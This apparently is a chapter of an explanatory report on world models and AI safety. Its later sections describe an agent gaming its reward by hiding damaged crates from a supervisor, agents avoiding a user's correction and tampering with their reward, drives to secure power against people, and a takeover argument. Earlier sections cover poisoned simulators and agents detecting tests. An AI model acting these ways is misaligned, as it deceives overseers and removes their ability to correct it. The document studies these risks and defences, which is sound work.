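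The case for independent testing is clearest when the same model both trains and tests an agent. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compares this to teaching to a flawed test. A self-driving car might practise in a model whose wet roads are less slippery than real ones, and learn to drive too fast in the rain. It would still score well if tested in the same model.

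The error can be large. In the two-corridor example, the model estimated the risk of a fall at 1%, when it was really 10%. Over 1,000 test trips in that model, the robot would fall about ten times and pass a test that allowed 20 falls. Over 1,000 real trips, it would fall about 100 times. A second world model, even one from another company, would expose the problem only if its training data contained enough falls.

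Real robots independently confirmed the ranking from the Veo tests. The safety scenarios were less independent, because one Gemini model filtered them, another edited the images, and the policies under test also belonged to the Gemini family. If Gemini models tend to miss a certain hazard, the tests could leave it out and the robot could also be unprepared for it.

An agent might behave differently in a generated world for two reasons. The simpler reason is that generated images differ slightly from real ones, and the agent may respond to the difference without recognising it as a sign of a test. The second is that a more capable agent might recognise the test and behave more carefully than it would elsewhere. Genie 4's worlds contain many clues, such as drifting objects and garbled text. Its output also carries an invisible watermark that software can detect, so an agent with the right tools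 might be able to tell that the world is generated without noticing any visible fault.

None of the studies above tests whether agents behave differently once they can tell that a world is generated. The agreement with real trials suggests that any such effect doesn't usually change how today's robot policies rank, but those trials took place in laboratories and measured success at harmless tasks. A partial check would be to generate new versions of real recordings from their first frames, then compare the actions the agent chooses at matching moments in the real and generated versions. If the actions differ, the test result can't be accepted as it stands. Even if they match, the agent might behave differently when the stakes are higher.

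These premises only have to hold well enough for the decision being made. Choosing which of two policies to develop further requires much less of them than letting one of the policies drive near people. No simulator is perfect, and engineers rely on simulators all the time, but they usually know where a hand-built one fails. A world model's limits are harder to know because they depend on training data that the tester may never have seen.

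Generated tests are more dependable when they find a fault, because the developer can check it. If the model shows a robot touching someone's hand, the developer can set up the scene with a dummy hand and see whether the prediction is right. Checking a false alarm takes an hour or so in the laboratory. A generated trip without an accident gives the developer nothing specific to check, and if the result is wrong, the first sign may be a real accident. The Veo team similarly recommends combining large-scale testing in simulation with careful small-scale testing on real hardware.

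### Checking a software agent's commands

A software agent can do permanent damage with one command, for example by deleting the wrong folder. One proposed safeguard is to have a text world model such as Qwen-AgentWorld predict the result of each command first. The agent runs the command only if the predicted result is harmless. This is a one-step test in a generated world, except that passing it immediately triggers the real command.

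*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) gives an example of how the check can fail. A script is supposed to delete old files from a project folder. The world model's prediction assumes that the computer has a setting that gives the folder's location, as many automated build systems do. The prediction would be right on a computer with that setting, but the agent's machine doesn't have it, so the command deletes system files instead.

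When the researchers tested existing text world models on a benchmark of difficult cases, the models were wrong in up to 95% of them. That figure applies to the worst categories and isn't an average over everyday commands. It still matters for security, because an attacker can choose which commands to send. A model that is right about 99 ordinary commands in 100 offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the one it gets wrong, which is a deliberate form of model exploitation.

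More training could correct some of these errors, but others are built into the approach. No program can work out how long every other program will run, and no model can predict the effect of a setting it has no information about. The world model can also create new risks because it keeps a record of what the agent has done, which may include passwords or other secrets that the agent has since deleted from the computer.

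Imgrund and colleagues recommend precautions but warn that these can't fully protect a system. Where a virtual machine is available, running the command on that isolated copy of the computer gives more reliable results than predicting them. Where there isn't one, a prediction may still catch careless mistakes. It seems reasonable to let a prediction block a command, but not to let it authorise one that the agent's ordinary permissions would forbid.

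Attackers can also interfere with the world model. Imgrund and colleagues cite earlier robotics research showing that someone who tampers with a simulator can plant hidden behaviour in a policy trained in it. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford warn that corrupting a machine's picture of its surroundings could turn a cybersecurity breach into a wrong manoeuvre or a misdirected military strike. They want developers to protect training data, software updates, sensors and simulation environments. The same precautions matter for testing, because an attacker who controls the test world could make an unsafe agent pass.

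### What the evidence should include

The Stanford brief concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. Many benchmarks measure how good a video looks, and a high score can hide weaknesses even on those that test physical understanding. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs co-wrote the brief, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

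The brief recommends that independent evaluators both run the tests and set the conditions. When a city buys a self-driving shuttle, the most useful simulator is often the manufacturer's own, because it includes details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults. But if the manufacturer also picks the test conditions, the city may be unable to tell a robust vehicle from one that does well only in those conditions. The city therefore needs access to the simulator or to an independently validated alternative.

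The brief also recommends that regulators specify how much real-world testing a system needs before deployment, however well it did in simulation. In the United States, it recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop shared evaluation methods and that the agencies for each sector define the relevant operating conditions. Until those methods mature, existing safety rules should continue to require rigorous field tests. Monitoring and incident reports would then catch some of the rare conditions that tests miss.

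These requirements would become stricter as a system gets closer to physical action, and they would depend on how people use the system rather than on the type of model. That seems sensible for a model like Genie, which might generate a game one day and a robot test the next. But field tests are slow and expensive, which is why developers turned to generated worlds. The brief doesn't specify how many real trials would be enough, and the number will differ a great deal between a warehouse cart and a robotaxi.

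*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), from the University of York, distinguishes prediction, which estimates what is likely to happen, from assurance, which gives justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe within its intended conditions. A model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To support a safety claim, an engineer also needs to know how the danger changes as visibility gets worse or a sensor becomes less reliable, which is a question about interventions.

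Zou wants the evidence to state the assumptions, uncertainties, causal relationships and operating limits that a safety claim depends on. The system must also be able to detect when those assumptions no longer hold and work out what this means for safe operation. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes writing the conditions for safe operation in a form that a computer can check. Conditions written this way can still be wrong about the world, so somebody would have to test them.

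For the warehouse cart, "no collisions in 10,000 generated trips" would fall well short of this standard. A more useful claim would include the top speed, floor types and lighting tested, how often workers stepped into the cart's path, and how closely the generated stopping distances matched real measurements. It would also specify what the cart does when its sensors detect water on the floor and the claim no longer applies.

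## What an agent with foresight may plan, and whether people can see it

Most of the failures described so far come from world models that are wrong. An agent can also cause trouble because its world model is right. A model that predicts the world well may predict the people in it too, including how they will score the agent's work and when they will correct it. The argument that this leads to unwanted plans has four premises:

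1. The agent picks the plan with the best predicted score.
2. The score only approximates what people want.
3. A good world model predicts how people will react to the agent.
4. Some available plans raise the score by influencing those people, or the scoring, instead of doing the task.

Suppose a supervisor records each crate that the warehouse cart delivers as sound or damaged. The cart gets 10 points for each crate recorded as sound. The warehouse gains 10 points for each crate that is actually sound and loses 20 points for each damaged one. Careful driving delivers seven sound crates, which earns the cart and the warehouse 70 points each. Fast driving delivers ten crates, four of them damaged. If the supervisor notices the damage, the cart scores only 60, so it drives carefully.

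If the model also predicts what the supervisor can see from her desk, the search finds a third plan, which is to drive fast and park the dented crates with the damage facing the wall. That plan scores 100 but leaves the warehouse 20 points worse off overall, so the better model has led to the worse result. An ensemble or an uncertainty penalty wouldn't prevent this, because those methods are designed to catch doubtful predictions and this one is correct.

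### How far the premises hold

Planners such as PlaNet and V-JEPA 2 are built to pick the plan with the best predicted score. It is harder to tell whether trained policies do the same. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but it may do this by instilling a habit, such as careful driving, that doesn't depend on predicting reward. The researcher Michael Cohen discusses this objection in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

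Imperfect scores are the source of reward hacking, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines as a value inversion between the written reward and the intended one.

The premise about predicting people is the weakest for today's robots. V-JEPA 2 often planned a single arm movement ahead, and DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps is about 17 seconds of Minecraft. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step per second, a reward an hour away counts for 0.99³⁶⁰⁰ of its value, or about two parts in 10¹⁶. Such an agent has almost no reason to spend weeks building a supervisor's trust. It could still turn a crate to the wall, because that brings a reward within seconds. Predicting people is more plausible for software agents, whose models learn from text that people wrote.

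Whether an influencing plan is available depends on what the agent can do. A cart can turn a crate round, but an agent with an email account and access to its own files has many more options.

### Tampering with the reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes the reward or by avoiding a correction. It can also tamper with the function's input, for example by turning the dents to the wall or, in the case of a self-driving car, by exploiting a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination.

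Their main example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each kind of object has its own reward value. The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but the program starts with these values reversed. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the values. The agent can also flip each value itself by standing on a particular square.

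An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the reward values of both diamonds and rocks to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

The simplest remedy changes how the agent scores imagined futures:

- ordinary agent: sum of rewards, each computed with the reward function in force at that future time
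- current-function agent: sum of rewards, all computed with today's reward function

Under the second rule, an agent gains nothing directly by planning to rewrite tomorrow's reward function. The results still depend on whether the agent takes into account that changing the reward function would change its later behaviour.

| Agent | Optimal behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
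| Uses today's function and foresees its own later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses today's function and ignores its own later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's intention as an unknown fact to learn | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

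The agent in the second row has more foresight than the one in the third and is harder to correct. It avoids the user because it predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. The agent in the third row plans as if its current reward function will always guide it, so it has no reason to prevent a correction.

Each remedy has a drawback. An agent that tries to learn the user's intention has a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this could include forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its designers misjudged how users express what they want. The agent in the last row has to answer a counterfactual question, and such questions generally can't be answered from recordings alone.

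To prevent input tampering, they consider basing the reward on the agent's belief about the state instead of the raw observation. A car that knows it has faked its GPS reading would then gain nothing, because it doesn't believe it has arrived. But the reward function has to interpret the belief correctly. A model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function didn't change too, it would encourage the opposite behaviour.

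These results show that intelligence doesn't inevitably lead to tampering. But they are proofs about idealised agents and rest on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms and the problem of writing a good reward to future work.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, are more pessimistic because they consider an agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives. In the cart's case, high rewards might mean "the crates are sound" or "the record lists the crates as sound". As long as nobody tampers with the record, all the data fit both hypotheses. A capable agent could find out which is right by altering the record once. The reward would go up, because it is computed from the record. The agent would then have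 a reason to control the record and to stop anyone from interfering.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by the same researchers in The Conversation, concludes that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. They argue that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

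The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: the agent has no strong built-in preference for the intended hypothesis, loses little by running the experiment, and can defeat human attempts to stop it. No current robot comes close to meeting the last condition. But the ambiguity exists whenever a reward arrives through a channel that the agent can affect, even if the agent isn't advanced.

Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about several remedies, including short horizons, imitation, risk aversion and quantilization. A quantilizer samples plans from a trusted source, such as human behaviour, and picks one at random from the best few per cent instead of taking the best. If human drivers would hide dents on one shift in 10,000, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would do so on at most one shift in 100. This limit is useful when people rarely choose the harmful plan and a single use of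 it does little damage.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun argues that an explicit world model makes an agent easier to control. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes an agent that searches for the action sequence with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost of the final predicted state + guardrail costs of all the predicted states

The task cost measures the distance from the goal. The guardrail costs penalise dangerous states, and nothing the agent learns can change them. They work much like the safety costs described earlier, inside an ordinary model-predictive control loop. An agent planning a trip from New York to Paris would first choose subgoals such as reaching the airport, then plan how to catch a taxi, with guardrail costs applied at each level.

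LeCun contrasts this with language models, which developers try to make safe through further training. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he objects that such training can cover only the common questions and will always leave others for which the system is unprepared. An agent that checks the predicted result of each plan can apply the same rule in a situation it has never encountered. His company, AMI Labs, describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the task to making aircraft safe.

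The design has an advantage because its fixed cost applies to predicted states, which combines two of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse. If the cart has a guardrail against dents and its model predicts dents, turning a crate to the wall doesn't lower the cost.

However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the prediction. LeCun criticises language models on the grounds that if each word has a chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The same formula describes errors in a rollout, so it also counts against long plans in his own design, although replanning and more abstract predictions may help. A large enough gain on the task can also outweigh a guardrail that is one term in a sum, unless designers make it a hard limit. And if the encoder keeps learning after the guardrail is fixed, the codes that the guardrail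 takes as input can change meaning.

### Byrnes's reply, and what LeCun has added since

The best-known criticism is about what to put in the fixed module. Byrnes makes it in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), a response to the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out the design. That paper proposes an unchangeable "intrinsic cost" with terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, and others that reward the agent for human company and happiness. A trainable critic estimates the future cost.

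Byrnes argues that the selfish drives work against human control. An agent that avoids an empty battery has a reason to secure its power supply against people who might not recharge it. Removing hunger from the list of drives wouldn't solve the problem, because power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

He also argues that nobody knows how to write drives that would make an agent kind. He imagines developers asking people to label video frames by whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain, training a network to predict the labels, and then freezing it. The network then has to judge scenes unlike any in its training data, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the agent has tried. A planner will search for errors in both. It might find that heavily drugged people who praise the agent get an excellent score, or that a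 video with strange textures scores higher than any real person.

This is another case of model exploitation, in which the agent exploits the cost network. *CriticHack*, where a robot learned to open the wrong drawer, provides small-scale evidence that this happens. The robot's mistakes were modest, so they support Byrnes's account of the mechanism more than his forecast of agents that seek power.

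LeCun acknowledges much of this in his 2024 lecture. He lists learning the cost modules among the problems to solve, along with preventing bad plans in parts of the world where the model is uncertain. He proposes to align systems by trial and error in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and he compares writing objectives to making laws. In the conversation with Manyika, he also proposes that future systems deliberately take some actions whose results they can't predict, to improve their models. A guardrail would have to screen those actions for safety, although its predictions are least reliable for them.

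*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes, including an "altruism controller". It acknowledges that the modified design would not be provably safe, but says that no other practical approach would be either.

LeCun now puts more weight on engineering. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He may be right about the cause of those incidents, but his 2024 answer relied on testing in sandboxes, so leaks are a problem for his approach too.

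LeCun's case is convincing for limits that engineers can measure, such as force, temperature or distance from a person. Byrnes's objection still holds for aims such as human welfare, because neither LeCun's lecture nor his later statements specify a cost function that would capture them.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goal in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system considers many plausible theories instead of committing to one.

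Such a system could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Suppose one theory has a 70% probability and gives a 1% risk of a fall in the wet corridor, while another has a 30% probability and gives a 10% risk. The average risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. A guardrail with a 2% limit would block the trip, but it would allow the trip if it used only the more likely theory. A more cautious version would use the highest risk given by any theory that remains plausible, which is 10% here.

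The hope is that more data and computation will make a predictor more accurate without giving it a reason to tamper with anything. One objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. A program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then carries out that action, is a planner, with all the problems described above. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. Restricting access to the system would reduce it only as long as everyone with a copy complied with the restrictions.

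Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a forecast of a bank's failure becomes public, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training a system to make accurate predictions that account for the effects of its own answers would therefore favor self-fulfilling ones. Designers can avoid this by training the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that prediction is less useful to someone who intends to act on it.

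It is also unclear whether anyone can build it. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not report a working system. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, that year to develop the idea. The plan needs trustworthy uncertainty estimates, which are still a weak point of world models, as Singh's tests on a four-legged robot showed. Bengio's group has a more sophisticated method in mind than the ensemble in those tests, but people and institutions are also far harder to model than a robot's gait.

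### Proofs about a modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Bengio, asks for a proof instead of an estimate. The framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers don't know.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
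- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proof might establish only that the chance of harm is below some limit. It can cover every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried. The agent can remain a black box if a verified filter checks its actions. The original form of shielding, with its hand-built model and formal rule, is a small example.

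The main objection is that the proof applies to the model, not to reality. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident in 1,000 steps is at most one in a million. If the model misplaces at most 0.01% of the probability at each step, the real chance could be higher by as much as

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This is a worst case, but the proof can't rule it out. The guarantee would hold only if the model's errors were far smaller or all made the predictions more pessimistic.

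Andrew Dickson makes a broader version of this objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that nobody has detailed enough models, or measurements of the starting conditions, to prove strong claims about things as complicated as human bodies and societies. Writing the specification is just as hard: a limit on a robot arm's force is easy to write down, but "do no serious harm to people" would need a mathematical definition of harm, which raises Byrnes's question about LeCun's cost module again.

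Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple was appointed to direct. Of the three parts, the verifier has probably benefited most from recent progress, since AI systems can now prove mathematical theorems, as LeCun acknowledged in Seoul. Better theorem provers don't supply the other two parts. The framework looks realistic for a machine in a fenced area, where engineers know the physics and can write down the limits, but much less so for an agent that negotiates with people by email.

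### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

All these proposals are easier to apply if developers know where to find an agent's predictions. Many agents have no separate world model, but two theorems show that a world model can still be inferred from sufficiently capable behaviour.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). Their agent makes near-optimal decisions across a wide range of changes to its environment and knows which change has occurred. They assume that the best decision depends on the environment and, in the basic version, that the decision affects only the payoff. An observer can then use the agent's choices to recover an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to the payoff. The model is more accurate when the agent's decisions are closer to optimal. The observer can use it to predict the effects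 of interventions, the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's choice changes. In the two-corridor example, suppose the wet corridor is slick on an unknown share p of days, and every trip on a slick day ends in a fall. The robot learns that a cleaner will dry the floor with probability q. The wet corridor is then worth 10 − 110 × p × (1 − q) points, compared with 5 for the dry one. If the robot starts to choose the wet corridor when q passes 55%, an observer can calculate from its behaviour alone that p = 5/(110 × 0.45), or about 10%.

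*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel and colleagues, deals with agents whose actions change the world. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and rules that don't change. For every goal made up of up to n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

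To find out how often the agent expects the cart's turn into the bay to succeed, an observer can proceed as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over n turns: at most k of them succeed, or more than k succeed.
2. Require a different first action for each option, so that this action reveals which one the agent is pursuing.
3. Repeat with higher values of k until the agent's choice switches.
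4. Divide the value of k at the switch by n.

If n is 10 and the agent switches at k = 7, the estimated success rate is about 70%. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. If the true probability is P, the error in each estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.7 points when n is 10,001. The guarantee does not cover agents that pursue only one-step goals, because they can succeed without knowing how one state leads to another.

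The theorem helps explain how the Manhattan route planners trained on shortest paths could find routes without a coherent map. They failed on detours, so they weren't general agents in the theorem's sense. An agent that could handle every detour and destination would have to encode the streets accurately.

However, the procedure recovers a model of the environment, not the agent's plan. An observer could learn that the agent correctly predicts what the supervisor will see, but not whether it intends to use that knowledge. The procedure also requires environments that are fully visible and simple enough to list, and an agent that accepts thousands of artificial goals. Most deployed agents meet none of these conditions.

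### Reading a plan inside a network

An agent that plans with an explicit world model leaves a record of the actions it considered, the states it predicted and the scores it assigned. Developers can inspect that record before the agent acts. If the model predicts images, they can watch the imagined rollout. If it predicts abstract codes, the codes must first be turned into pictures. LeCun's lecture includes pictures that a separately trained decoder produced from the codes of the earlier V-JEPA model. A decoder can recover only the information kept in the codes, and it may fill in the rest with plausible details.

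The record can also omit the reason for a plan. DreamerV3's imagined rollouts last 16 steps in training, and the critic reduces everything after that to one number. If a cart turns a crate to the wall for a reward that depends on a supervisor at step 40, the rollout shows the cart turning the crate and a high value at the end, but not the supervisor.

Agents without an explicit model leave no such record, but some plan anyway. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025), studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its recurrent network learned only from reward, with no built-in world model or search procedure.

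The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions mapped the agent's planned route, often many moves in advance.

They then watched the map develop. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed routes that turned out not to work. The plans became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move. Finally, the researchers altered the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and the agent often followed it. This last test matters most because it shows that the representation influences the agent's behaviour.

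*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, found a visible sign of the same process in a similar agent. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, and did so much less when the researchers gave it time to compute before moving. An observer who saw only the movements might have thought the circling was a mistake.

These experiments show that people can read and change a plan inside a network that nobody designed to plan. But the researchers had advantages that a safety inspector would lack. The board is small, its squares match locations in the network, and the researchers knew in advance that a Sokoban plan consists of steps and pushes. To find the cart's plan for the dented crates, an inspector would need a probe for what the supervisor can see from her desk, and would have to think of testing for that before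 knowing about the plan.
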